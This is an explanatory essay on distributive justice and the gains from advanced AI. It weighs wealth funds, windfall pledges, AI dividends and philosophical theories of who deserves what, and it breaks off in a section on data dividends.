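# Should philosophical argument decide how the gains from advanced AI are shared?

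## What is to be shared, and what deciding by philosophical argument would mean

The gains from advanced AI are the extra income, wealth and useful services that highly capable AI systems produce, whoever receives them at first. Who should end up with them, and why, is a question for public policy and for distributive justice, the part of political philosophy concerned with who should have how much. The subject is ancient, but AI raises it in a new form because a few companies build the most capable systems, and those systems may come to do much of the work that now earns people a living.

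Some of the gains reach the public without any policy, as better or cheaper services. How much reaches them this way depends heavily on what the owners of an invention choose to do with it. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the three-point seat belt. The company let every other carmaker use the design without paying royalties, and it soon spread around the world.

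Economists divide national income into the labour share, which goes to workers, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of machines, software, buildings and companies. In *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, Milanovic (2026) expects the capital share to grow. AI lets a firm produce the same output with less labour, so capital per worker rises, and owners collect a larger part of national income unless the rate of profit falls far enough to cancel that rise. He grants that AI may also raise some workers' wages by making their skills more valuable, but he expects capital to gain more. Since shareholders are mostly well-off, income inequality would then rise too. In the United States, the richest tenth of the population own 93% of all company shares, as Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

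The gains may also be concentrated among a few of the owners. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues point out in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that an AI firm can serve one more customer at little extra cost, which favours large firms and could leave only a few in the industry. They add that economists are far from agreeing on this.

Existing taxes would return part of the money to the public, though perhaps a smaller part than they return from wages. According to Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, income tax and social insurance take an average of 34.9% of the cost of employing someone in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while the average statutory tax rate on company profits is 20.2%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because many shareholders also pay tax on dividends and capital gains. Still, a government that relies on taxing wages could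 lose revenue if income moves from wages to profits. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that would collect the gains, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he fears an economy stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

### The main proposals

Most proposals are either redistribution or predistribution. Redistribution moves income or wealth through taxes and transfers after someone has earned it. Predistribution spreads ownership, skills or access beforehand, so that earnings are less unequal.

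The Windfall Clause is redistribution by private promise, and its terms are unusually exact. A firm that signs it binds itself, in advance and voluntarily, to donate part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. O'Keefe and colleagues set the threshold for a windfall at around 1% of gross world product, the value of everything that the world economy produces in a year. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. The firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of the slice between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. A firm whose profits equalled 2% of gross world product would therefore owe

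(0 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 1) = 0.209% of gross world product,

or about a tenth of its profits. In dollars, a firm that earned $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion, would give away about $488 billion. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Apple's profits stood at roughly 0.06% of gross world product, and the only firm that had reached even the 1% bracket was Saudi Aramco, the state oil company.

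The promise costs a firm little as long as a windfall is improbable, which is part of why O'Keefe and colleagues think American company law allows directors to make it. Even so, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that a major AI company would sign by 2025 at 1%, and the question resolved No (*Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, 2020).

A public wealth fund, in which the government holds shares or other investments on behalf of its citizens, does not depend on a firm's goodwill. Norway and Alaska already have such funds, built with money from oil. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, a US senator from Vermont, introduced a bill for a one-time tax of 50% on the largest American AI companies, payable in their own stock. His office estimates, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that the fund would hold $7 trillion and that a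 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has also proposed a fund, but has not settled where the money would come from. Gardels recalls that its chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier suggested a yearly levy of 2.5% of the market value of large companies, also payable in shares. At that rate, a fund that kept every share would need more than 25 years to own the half that Sanders would take at once.

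Funds of this kind differ in size and in who controls the companies. Milanovic compares giving each citizen AI shares that they cannot resell with nationalising the companies and paying out the profits through a fund. Citizens' incomes would be much the same under both, but only nationalisation would put the state in charge. Sanders' bill leans towards nationalisation, since a commission of seven would vote the public's shares and could block company decisions. Interest in public ownership extends beyond the left. President Trump told reporters in June 2026, "You make them a partnership in this revolution," as Lichtenberg reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*.

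An AI dividend is a regular cash payment to the public out of the wealth that AI creates. The money could come from a fund, as in Sanders' plan, or from an ordinary tax. Jay Chaudhary argues in Capita's *The New Commons* (2025) that AI wealth should follow the same rule as oil in Alaska, where companies profit from drilling and residents receive a yearly payment because the oil belongs to the public.

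Taxes on capital are the least novel idea on the list. Amodei suggests that taxes on the relevant companies, or a higher tax on capital gains, could pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would instead tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. If AI causes mass unemployment, the revenue would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Because this tax falls on the use of AI, customers might pay part of it through higher prices.

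Nearly all of these plans would share the gains within a single country, so a dividend for everyone in America would pay nothing to a farmer in Malawi. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, want poorer countries to receive a share of the economic gains, along with technology and the training to use it, under rules that keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, proposes a dividend system for the whole world. O'Keefe and colleagues also intended windfall donations to benefit the whole world, which they see as one advantage over taxes, since taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them.

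The Windfall Clause has drawn criticism from people who share its aim. Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that after-the-fact payments may not be enough to include people in the economy and in politics, and that spreading the opportunity to benefit from AI early could prevent some of the inequality. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, also want to act before wealth and power concentrate. There are many other proposals, and Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a catalogue of policies for AI's economic disruption.

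### Three questions in one

The $1,000 dividend raises three questions. The first, about justice, is whether an equal payment to every resident of one rich country is a just division, or whether more should go to people who have lost their jobs, to the poorest people anywhere, or to the investors who took the risk. The second, about knowledge, is how anyone could tell which of these answers is correct, if any of them is. The third, about authority, is who may impose an answer on people who reject it.

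Advocates often run the three together. In announcing his bill, Sanders argued that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", which is a reason to think the public deserves a share. He also argued there that workers, parents and communities must make the decisions, which concerns authority. Somebody could accept either claim and reject the other. The first would also seem to support a share for all of humanity, while the bill provides one for Americans. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI addresses authority by inviting the public to choose among its ideas "through the democratic process", but citizens still have to work out which idea they ought to choose.

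Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate the questions more carefully. They argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this claim from a right to a say in how the technology is governed, though they think that right probably exists too. They call the delivery of these benefits an empirical question, to take up once people know what they are aiming for.

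The separation matters because answering one question does not answer the next. A woman may know that her brother ought to give more money to their mother and still have no right to take it from his account. A court has the right to settle a dispute over a will, even though it sometimes settles it badly. The same problem arises in The Windfall Clause, which proposes that the body handing out the money be both effective at doing good and politically legitimate. A small board of experts might be effective without being legitimate.

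However, moral argument extends beyond the question of justice. Whether a majority has the right to overrule a minority about money is also a moral question, and people who defend democratic authority do so with arguments.

### What philosophical argument consists of

Philosophical deliberation means testing moral principles by argument, by examples and by checking them for consistency. People who are not philosophers do it too, as when a nurse wonders whether her view of inheritance fits her view of lottery winnings. Public deliberation is an exchange of reasons among citizens or their representatives before they make a collective decision. A good parliamentary debate contains some of each. Public deliberation ends in a vote or a settlement that binds even those who lost the argument, whereas philosophical deliberation may never end, and a better objection can always reopen any judgement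 it reaches about what is right.

Deciding by philosophical argument means using philosophical deliberation to work out what a just division would be, and choosing policy because it fits the result. A legislature, a company's board or an individual voter could do this. It need not put professors in charge, although critics suspect that it tends to.

The usual account of such reasoning is reflective equilibrium, a term from *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by the philosopher John Rawls. The reasoner revises both principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose four flatmates split the heating bill equally because that seems fair. One of them travels for work most of the winter and feels she is overpaying. The others agree, and they adopt the principle that everyone should pay for the heat they use. But then the flatmate with bad lungs, who needs a warm room, owes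 the most, and all four think this is wrong. So they amend the principle, sharing the cost of the heat that anyone needs for their health and charging by use for the rest. Then someone points out that without heating the pipes would have frozen and ruined everyone's belongings, including the traveller's. She decides her complaint was partly mistaken and agrees to pay a little more.

The example is small, but it shows the important feature of the method, which is that correction runs both ways. Cases overturned principles twice, and then reflection overturned a judgement about a case. The method also has an obvious weakness, because beliefs can fit together and still be false, and two people who begin with different judgements may reach different stable sets of beliefs.

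Philosophers use the term "reasonable disagreement" for disagreement that persists among informed people who argue in good faith. Moral uncertainty is a related condition in which one person does not know which moral theory or principle is correct.

Deep uncertainty is uncertainty about the facts so great that people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. The economics of AI comes close to it. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) describe the nature, timing and size of AI's effects on the American economy as highly uncertain, and they analyse scenarios with different mixtures of growth, inequality and job losses. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise has separate recommendations for unemployment of about 5%, for 10%, and for unprecedented levels. Basic income and public wealth funds appear only in the last group, where the company says it is least sure of the answer.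 Someone who was certain about what justice requires could still not know which of these outcomes to plan for.

### The theories, briefly

Five theories and one thought experiment recur throughout the debate. Utilitarians hold that the best policy produces the most total well-being, counting everyone's equally. Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities of income and wealth only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. He supports it with a thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. Under Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, people may keep whatever they acquired justly or received by free exchange or gift from someone entitled to it, however unequal the result, unless they owe it as redress for a past injustice. Luck egalitarians hold that inequality is unfair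 when it comes from luck that people could not control, but acceptable when it comes from their own choices. Sufficientarians hold that justice requires everyone to have enough, and that inequality above that level is not wrong in itself.

The veil of ignorance is a procedure for finding principles, so it is an answer to the question about knowledge, while the others describe what a just division would be. None of them establishes who may put that division into effect.

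### Four positions on how to proceed

People disagree about what should settle how the gains from AI are shared. Some think moral argument should decide. They would work out what the best principles imply and choose the policy that follows. Others think citizens should decide, because a fair democratic procedure gives a policy an authority that no philosophical proof could. A third group would look for an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on a political principle for different moral reasons. A utilitarian and a luck egalitarian, for example, might back the same wealth fund without agreeing on why. A fourth group would leave some of the question open for now, because most of the gains have not arrived and a division fixed today could be hard to undo.

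## The case for letting moral argument decide

The case begins with the claim that anyone who defends a way of dividing the gains, including leaving them with whoever earns them, relies on some principle about who should have what. A principle that nobody has examined is more likely to be mistaken than one that has survived criticism. So people should examine their principles before they choose between a wealth fund, a windfall pledge and doing nothing. Critics can challenge each step, and even if the argument succeeds, it supports only examining principles, not obeying the result.

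### Doing nothing needs a principle too

Even a government that leaves AI profits alone does not avoid questions of principle, because it still enforces the property, contract and copyright rules that settle much of who gets paid. Furendal (2024) points out in *Collective ownership of AI* that states already limit owners through tax law, which takes a share of their profits, and safety law, which stops them from using machines in especially dangerous ways.

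His examples from AI make the point better. Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist, spent years posting fantasy pictures online with detailed descriptions, and image generators learned to imitate his style. Whether anyone owes him money depends on copyright law. AI companies have interpreted that law in their own favour, and copyright holders have contested their interpretation in court. The programming forum Stack Overflow sold AI developers access to answers that its users had written for one another. When users complained, the company pointed to a clause in its terms of service that made the answers its property. In neither case could a government have simply left the money where it was, because the law determined who got it in the first place.

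*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) sets out another of Rawls's reasons for doubting that market outcomes are just merely because markets produced them. Even if people enter every trade freely, the trades may together, over time, leave some people so poor that they have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. Rawls therefore wanted the main institutions of society to follow rules that keep the background conditions for trade just. Nozick would disagree, but he would need a principle of his own to explain why fair trades justify whatever they lead to.

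The claim is about how people justify a distribution, which may have little to do with how it came about. Legislators often arrive at a tax rate that nobody chose on principle, for example by compromising between one party's 30% and the other's 20%. A citizen may still ask why she should pay it, and "that was the bargain" is a good answer only if fair bargains bind people. Moral particularists, who think people can judge cases correctly without general principles, would reject the opening claim. But they would have some trouble with a dividend, because it applies one rule to millions of strangers and somebody has to say which differences between them matter.

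### Why facts cannot settle it alone

In *Facts and Principles* (2003), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a general reason why we can't leave the sharing of gains from advanced AI to economics, as many people would prefer. Bertram (2003) lays out the argument's three premises in *Cohen on facts and principles*.

Suppose a man supports an AI dividend because AI will put many people out of work. Cohen would ask why that fact supports a dividend. His first premise is that there must be an explanation, perhaps that society should support people who lose their livelihood through no fault of their own. His second is that the explanation contains a deeper principle, which the man could still believe if AI put nobody out of work. That principle may also depend on a fact, such as the fact that people without an income suffer. But then there must be a reason why suffering matters, perhaps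 that people ought to relieve it when they can do so without much sacrifice. The man could believe that even if losing an income hurt nobody. Cohen's third premise is that this questioning soon reaches a principle that depends on no fact. So every principle that depends on facts reflects one that does not.

One reader of Bertram's post compared this with Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise won't accept any inference until Achilles adds the rule behind it as a further premise, and then demands a rule for the new inference, without end. Cohen had already answered the comparison in his article. He wrote that he was asking what justifies a principle, not what makes an inference valid, and that his questions do come to an end.

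Cohen did not say which fundamental principles are correct, or even whether moral principles are objectively true. Nor did he think people acquire them without experience of the world. His main target was Rawls, who lets the people behind the veil of ignorance know general facts about society when they choose their principles. Cohen thought these people choose rules for regulating a society, and that such rules derive from something deeper, such as the idea that people are free and equal. Bertram suggests that followers of Rawls could concede this and keep using the veil, because it might still be the best way to find the deeper principles, and because the rules are what most people want to know about in practice. Ronzoni and Valentini (2008), in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*, also think Rawls's approach survives, because Cohen's thesis is about the logical structure of moral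 beliefs.

Another reader of the post made a point that matters more for policy. People need not be surest of the deepest principle in the chain. A woman might be more certain that nobody should go hungry while AI companies earn trillions than of any abstract principle that would explain why. In reflective equilibrium, her judgement about hunger could then support the principle. Bertram replied that Cohen could accept this as an account of how people reach and clarify their beliefs.

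Cohen's argument has a narrow but useful implication for the debate about AI. Even with an accurate forecast of the labour share, a government needs a principle that the forecast cannot supply to decide what to do. But Cohen gives no reason to expect that two people who trace their principles back as he describes will agree.

### Choosing the destination first

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would settle the aim, which they call the "normative destination", before the means of delivery. Sanders' wealth fund would pay Americans, while the Windfall Clause is meant to benefit the whole world. An economist could estimate how much each would pay and to whom, but ranking them also requires a view about who should benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments that the destination should be material benefit for everyone, and they add that an opportunity to benefit is not enough. By that standard, a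 dividend for Americans could be at most part of a just policy.

Furendal likewise calls analysing the philosophical and political values "the first step" before pursuing a particular policy. His own analysis shows how this step can change the case for a policy. One popular argument is that AI companies should pay the people whose data trained their models. This works fairly well for an artist, who could sell a licence to use her pictures. But an ordinary person's data are practically worthless until a company combines them with everyone else's, so paying people for their own contribution would give most of them next to nothing. A large dividend for everybody therefore needs another justification.

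Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling when it rests on the worry that AI could concentrate enough economic and political power to threaten the institutions that protect justice and democracy. Someone who came to share that worry would care less about the size of the dividend and more about who votes the fund's shares.

### Whether examination improves a principle

Examining moral principles is worth the effort only if examined principles are better than unexamined ones. Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his work on animals and global poverty, argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that they are. Leading philosophers before him, among them A. J. Ayer and C. D. Broad, had denied that it was their job to tell people what to do. Singer replied that a good person could live by her society's moral code without thinking only if the code were perfect and undisputed. Otherwise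 she has to work out for herself what to do, which is hard because she must gather facts, decide which are relevant, combine them with her moral views and watch for her own bias. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments well and has plenty of time should reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone with neither advantage. Singer's argument applies to AI because no society has yet had to divide the income from machines that do most of its work, so there is no settled code to follow.

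Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, supports Singer by appealing to everyday experience. A person who wonders whether it would be wrong to take a certain job usually gathers information, thinks about similar cases and talks to people she respects, and then trusts her later judgement over her first reaction. Lohmar argues that if this preparation makes her more reliable, then moral philosophers, who prepare for longer and have other trained people to criticise them, should be more reliable than the average person.

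The argument is weakest where it relies on people's confidence that their own moral views have improved. A weather forecaster can check her forecasts against the weather, but nobody has a list of correct moral answers, and a person may feel surer after a week's thought only because she has got used to her opinion. Lohmar answers that people can often say exactly what was wrong with their first reaction. They had a fact wrong, favoured themselves or overlooked something important. This is better evidence of improvement than a feeling of confidence, but it shows only that they have removed some errors, not that they have reached the truth.

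### Informing the decision or settling it

The case so far supports a weak version of the view, on which moral argument should inform the decision. On the strong version, people should follow the argument's conclusion. Suppose philosophical argument convinces a senator that people everywhere have an equal claim to the gains. If argument should only inform her, she can weigh this conclusion against what her voters want and what other governments are likely to do. If she should follow the conclusion, she has to vote for whatever best meets that equal claim, even if she loses the next election as a result. Whether she has the right to impose the conclusion on her voters is a separate dispute about authority.

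The strong version asks much more of philosophy. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo, 2025) shows why by distinguishing valid arguments, whose conclusions follow from their premises, from sound ones, whose premises are also true. Mintz-Woo thinks moral philosophers are good at valid arguments, because they know the theories that might be correct and can work out what each one implies. He does not think this tells them which theory is correct. Philosophers disagree widely despite having the same information, and even if some group held the right beliefs more often, nobody could reliably tell which group it was. He also rejects Singer's emphasis on time, because if two people reason from the same starting point to the same conclusion, the slower one is not more of an expert.

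Mintz-Woo thinks philosophers should explain what each theory implies and let members of the public decide, by their own values, which theory to accept. (He is writing about how individuals form moral beliefs, not how a society should choose its laws.) For example, a voter might want to pay people whom AI has put out of work because she thinks they were unlucky. A philosopher could point out that people born without any talent that employers want were unlucky too. The voter might then extend the payment to them, or she might realise that luck was never her real reason. Either way she understands her own view better, and the philosopher has not needed to know which answer is right. The weak version needs only this kind of help, while the strong version requires a sound argument and people who can recognise that it is sound.

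### Motivated reasoning

People who own AI shares have a financial reason to find Nozick convincing, and people who expect a dividend have a financial reason to prefer Rawls. A clever person can usually find a respectable theory to support the policy that benefits him. The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in an essay reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, arguing that people's political convictions come largely from past circumstances, passions and interests, and that it would be naive to treat them as products of moral reason alone. Philosophical training may not solve the problem, since skill at argument also helps people make excuses. Mintz-Woo grants that philosophers have biases, perhaps even on subjects within their own field, and that people can give convincing reasons for false moral beliefs as well as true ones.

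Lohmar thinks that debate corrects much of this, because even if a philosopher looks harder than most people for support for what he already believes, he then has to face colleagues who disagree. This is a fair reply when the colleagues have different interests. If they all live in rich countries, a preference for national dividends could go largely unchallenged.

A better reply is that people who keep their principles to themselves are no less biased. An executive who opposes a tax on AI because it would slow innovation has left out a moral premise, perhaps that faster innovation matters more than the incomes of the people it displaces. Once she states it, others can ask her to justify it. Her bias does less harm if her argument is one among several, as in the weak version, than if everyone had agreed in advance to obey whichever argument won.

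### Conclusions too strange to accept

Broad thought it was a philosopher's job to check whether people's moral beliefs are consistent. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, a lecture that looks back on his dispute with Broad, points out that this has practical consequences, because someone whose beliefs are inconsistent has to change one of them. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but most do not condemn people who fail to give a similar sum to save a child's life in a poor country. Singer concludes that people should give much more. But he admits that someone could instead decide that it is not wrong to leave the child in the pond.

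Few people say that. More often, people assume that the argument must contain a mistake, even if nobody has found it. Singer recalls hearing about a Harvard professor who told his students, in effect, that the conclusion clearly couldn't be right but it was interesting to find out where Singer had gone wrong.

We can't tell from logic alone whether the professor was being sensible or stubborn. The philosopher John Arthur objected that Singer's reasoning would oblige people to give away a spare kidney or an eye whenever this did slightly more good than keeping it, and he thought people plainly had no such obligation. Chris Croy came across Arthur's objection in an ethics class at a community college in Missouri. He read everything he could find about kidney donation and then gave a kidney to a stranger, starting a chain that provided kidneys for four people. Croy acted on the same implication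 that led Arthur to reject Singer's principle.

AI dividends could divide people in the same way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that one person in ten lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day. An extra $1,000 would do far more for such a person than for the average American, so a utilitarian seems committed to sending the whole American dividend abroad. A voter who finds this absurd might give up utilitarianism, accept the conclusion, or question the facts, since Congress would probably repeal a dividend that paid no Americans. Her sense of absurdity carries some weight, as judgements about cases do in reflective equilibrium. But she should ask where it comes from, since she would lose $1,000 if the conclusion were right, and a farmer in Malawi might not find it strange.

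This is a serious difficulty for the strong version. The voter has no verdict to follow until she decides which of her beliefs to give up, and she cannot decide that from the argument alone. The problem is much smaller for people who want argument only to inform policy, because the voter now knows what she must give up to keep each belief.

### Reasoning about a perfect world

Ideal theory is reasoning about what a perfectly just society would be like, usually assuming that everyone obeys its rules. The philosopher Charles Mills attacked it in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). He argued that theorists who begin by imagining a society without racism, sexism or class domination will have little to say about how to repair the damage these have done. He thought the omission suited the well-off white men who made up most of the profession. An equal AI dividend might be just among people who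 had always been equals, but it is harder to defend in a country whose laws once kept some recipients' grandparents out of the jobs and neighbourhoods where other families built the wealth they now hold in shares.

The economist Amartya Sen makes a different criticism in *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (2006, also in Goodin and Pettit's anthology). He argues that people don't need a description of a perfectly just society to tell which of two arrangements is juster, and couldn't rely on one to do so. If the United States provided health insurance for everyone, he says, this might well be an advance in justice, but the country would still not be a just society. A theory that only separated just societies from all others would therefore put it in the same group before and after the reform. Kamm reports in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen compares judging justice without an ideal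 to judging that a particular Picasso is worse than a particular Van Gogh, which nobody needs a perfect picture to do.

One policy can be closer to a theorist's ideal than another and still be worse. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen notes that someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red. Similarly, a person whose ideal is a worldwide AI fund under democratic control might prefer no fund to a national one that a ruling party could use against its critics.

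However, Mills and Sen both accepted moral argument. Mills wanted theorists to start from actual injustice, and Sen wanted the public to reason about real alternatives. Both projects need principles, since anyone who thinks health insurance would make a country juster must have a reason, which others can examine. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, concedes that a government choosing between available options needs only to know which is juster, but he also asks whether it matters that some things are simply unjust. It probably does to a worker who wants to know whether her employer has wronged her and would get little comfort from hearing that other employers are worse. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues that theories of perfect justice have a use but that theorists should give priority to changes that would make the world more just.

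Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid part of the criticism because they start from present-day poverty and global economic rules that help to cause inequality, rather than assuming a just world. Their goal is also a minimum, that everyone should benefit, rather than a perfect society. But Sen's point about ranking still applies. One plan might pay every person in the world $50 a year, while another, at the same total cost, might pay $500 a year to the poorest tenth and nothing to anyone else. Only the first reaches everyone, yet many people who believe that everyone has a claim would choose the second. To defend that choice, they would need a further principle about how much extra weight to give the poorest people's claims.

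## The arguments for and against sharing, followed to their implications

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for universal benefit, which differ in who can make a claim, when the claim runs out and who has to pay. Accepting any of them means accepting more than the sharing of AI profits. Some of these further commitments are awkward, but so are some that come with letting the owners keep the gains.

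### Unmet needs

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh assume only a right to what a minimally decent life requires, such as food, health care, shelter and schooling, rather than the full list of rights in international law, which includes paid holidays. They add that technology is sometimes the only way to secure these things and often the best. Mobile phones, for example, have helped people in poor countries to earn a living and get information without the overheads and conditions of foreign aid. So when people lack the essentials, their claim to a technology can override its owner's right to control it, for example if one company holds the only effective drug in an epidemic.

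Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that people do not yet need AI in this way for most purposes, but they think the content of human rights grows with what a society can provide. Nobody had a right to antibiotics before they existed, and if AI made good medical advice almost free, a person who could not get it might have a complaint that her grandparents did not.

The usual objection is that states, not companies, have the duty to fulfil human rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that when a state cannot or will not do so, the duty passes to whoever is best able to help, which may be the company that controls the technology. The reply makes sense in an emergency, but a permanent arrangement of this kind would let a negligent government pass its costs to someone else.

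The claim also ends once everyone has enough, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. In *Are human rights enough?*, the historian Samuel Moyn imagines a modern Croesus who owns everything in the world but hates poverty and repression, and who gives everybody food, health care and even vacations. Every human right is fulfilled, yet everyone else lives on what he provides. An AI company that owned the whole economy and paid everyone a decent basic income would be in the same position. A reviewer of Moyn's work in the magazine Commonweal asks why anyone should mind, if Silicon Valley can one day automate the production of food and energy, and answers that great wealth brings power. A sufficientarian could accept the company's payments as a just division and still object to its power, but anyone who thinks the division itself is unjust needs a different argument.

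### Doing great good at small cost

Act consequentialists hold that people must always do whatever would have the best results overall. Many philosophers find this too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base their argument from beneficence, or doing good for others, on the milder principle that people ought to do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice. The owners of advanced AI could do something extraordinarily good by sharing its benefits widely, so by this argument they should.

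One objection is that AI is expensive. Furendal reports estimates that the Transformer, the 2017 Google design that language models grew out of, cost about $900 to train, while Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $190 million in 2023. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost should be judged relative to the good it does, which in this case is vast. They acknowledge that other philosophers, including Richard Miller, think the absolute cost matters too.

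Measuring cost relative to the good done makes the mild principle much more demanding. A nurse who could save several lives by giving away a third of her salary would be giving up little relative to the good she did. If she must do it, the principle demands nearly as much as the consequentialism it replaced. Supporters could avoid this by measuring cost in absolute terms. An owner with $100 billion would hardly notice the loss of $10 billion, so the principle would still apply to the largest AI fortunes, though less clearly to a company that had not yet earned back what it spent.

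Gabriel and Kasirzadeh regard the claim to a share based on beneficence as universal and without an upper limit. That seems too generous. A share of the gains would do nothing extraordinary for a comfortable dentist, so beneficence gives her a weak claim at most. Because beneficence is about results, it would also favour sharing less now if that left much more to share later. Someone who defends a dividend on this ground has to give it up if the economic evidence shows that waiting would do more good.

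### Luck of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a rich country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's third argument applies luck egalitarianism to such facts. They argue that those who have had good luck share a responsibility to make the world fairer. Access to technology has strongly influenced which countries prosper, so sharing AI is one way to meet that responsibility. The argument would apply even if rich countries had never wronged poor ones. It would also apply after everyone had enough, because an unchosen gap between the comfortable and the rich is still unfair.

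One objection to sharing technology is that the rich could simply send money instead. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the rich are not sending enough, and that technology shapes people's opportunities for a long time. They have more trouble answering people who agree that the world is unfair but deny that this alone gives anyone a duty to change it. On this view, a man may be sorry that his neighbour was born with a weak heart without owing her anything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that fairness is a weighty reason in ordinary life, and they look for further support in how the world economy works.

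The argument from luck has a difficult implication for American supporters of a dividend, because it also applies across borders. Sanders' dividend would go to rich and poor Americans alike and to nobody abroad, so it would widen the global inequality that the argument implies is unjust. An American cleaner may be poor by her own country's standards, but she was lucky in where she was born, so globally she may be one of the people who should pay. A politician who wants to compensate Americans for bad luck in the job market must explain why luck in talents matters and luck in citizenship does not. He could say that fellow citizens owe one another more because they obey the same laws and pay for the same institutions. This is a respectable view, but it justifies the dividend by citizenship instead of luck.

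### What AI is made from

Many people think the public has a share in AI because the public helped to make it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh develop this idea in two versions of the argument from the "global tree of knowledge". The first holds that science is a cooperative practice that has lasted for centuries, and that those who draw on its results should put something back. AI developers draw on the logic of Leibniz and Boole and on a great deal of publicly funded research. The second holds that people now living who contribute to AI should get a fair return, including the miners who dig the rare earths, the teachers who train the workforce and the taxpayers who fund the laboratories. Most of them already earn wages, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that the wages are fair.

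Nozick denied that people must pay for public goods that simply come their way. Someone who enjoys the sight of a neighbour's garden does not owe the neighbour for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it, which is more like walking into the garden and taking cuttings to sell. The comparison helps their case, although the public may have less to complain about if it loses none of its knowledge.

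It is also doubtful that everyone has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention young children and the inhabitants of remote islands as possible exceptions. Since nobody can trace each person's contribution, and very many people have clearly made one, they propose treating everyone as a contributor. This rule is practical and sensible, but it would not persuade someone who thinks that large contributors should get much more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave open how much each person should receive and whether the shares should be equal.

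The argument is hard to confine to AI. A dentist did not discover anaesthetics or germ theory, but she uses both every day to earn her living. In a passage that appears in NJFAC's *A Basic Income for All*, the economist Herbert Simon applied the same reasoning to all income. He compared the richest countries with the poorest and concluded that social capital, the advantages people get from belonging to a particular society, produces about 90% of income in places like the United States. He saw a moral case for a flat income tax of 90% to return that money to its owners, and thought 70% would be enough to pay for every government programme. Someone who likes the AI dividend but dislikes Simon's tax could justify the difference by the larger size of AI fortunes. That may well be a reason to tax them more heavily than dentists' incomes, but it is unrelated to where the knowledge came from.

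Simon's version and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's also differ on who is owed a share. Simon thought the members of each society jointly owned its social capital, which would support a national dividend. In Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's version, the tree of knowledge belongs to humanity. Popular statements often blur the two. The AI Pledge for Humanity, whose signatories include the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, describes AI as "trained on the labor of all" and as building on "discoveries we all funded" through government grants. Writers all over the world supplied the text, but taxpayers in relatively few countries funded most of the grants.

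### Paying for data, or for the commons

Paying people according to the measured contribution of their data could produce very unequal payments. In *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated such payments with ten datasets and several common machine-learning methods. They estimated how much worse a model would perform without each piece of data and divided an imaginary pot of money accordingly. Under some designs, the payments were much more unequal than incomes in the United States. In many cases, the median payment to one demographic group was less than 80% of the median payment to another.

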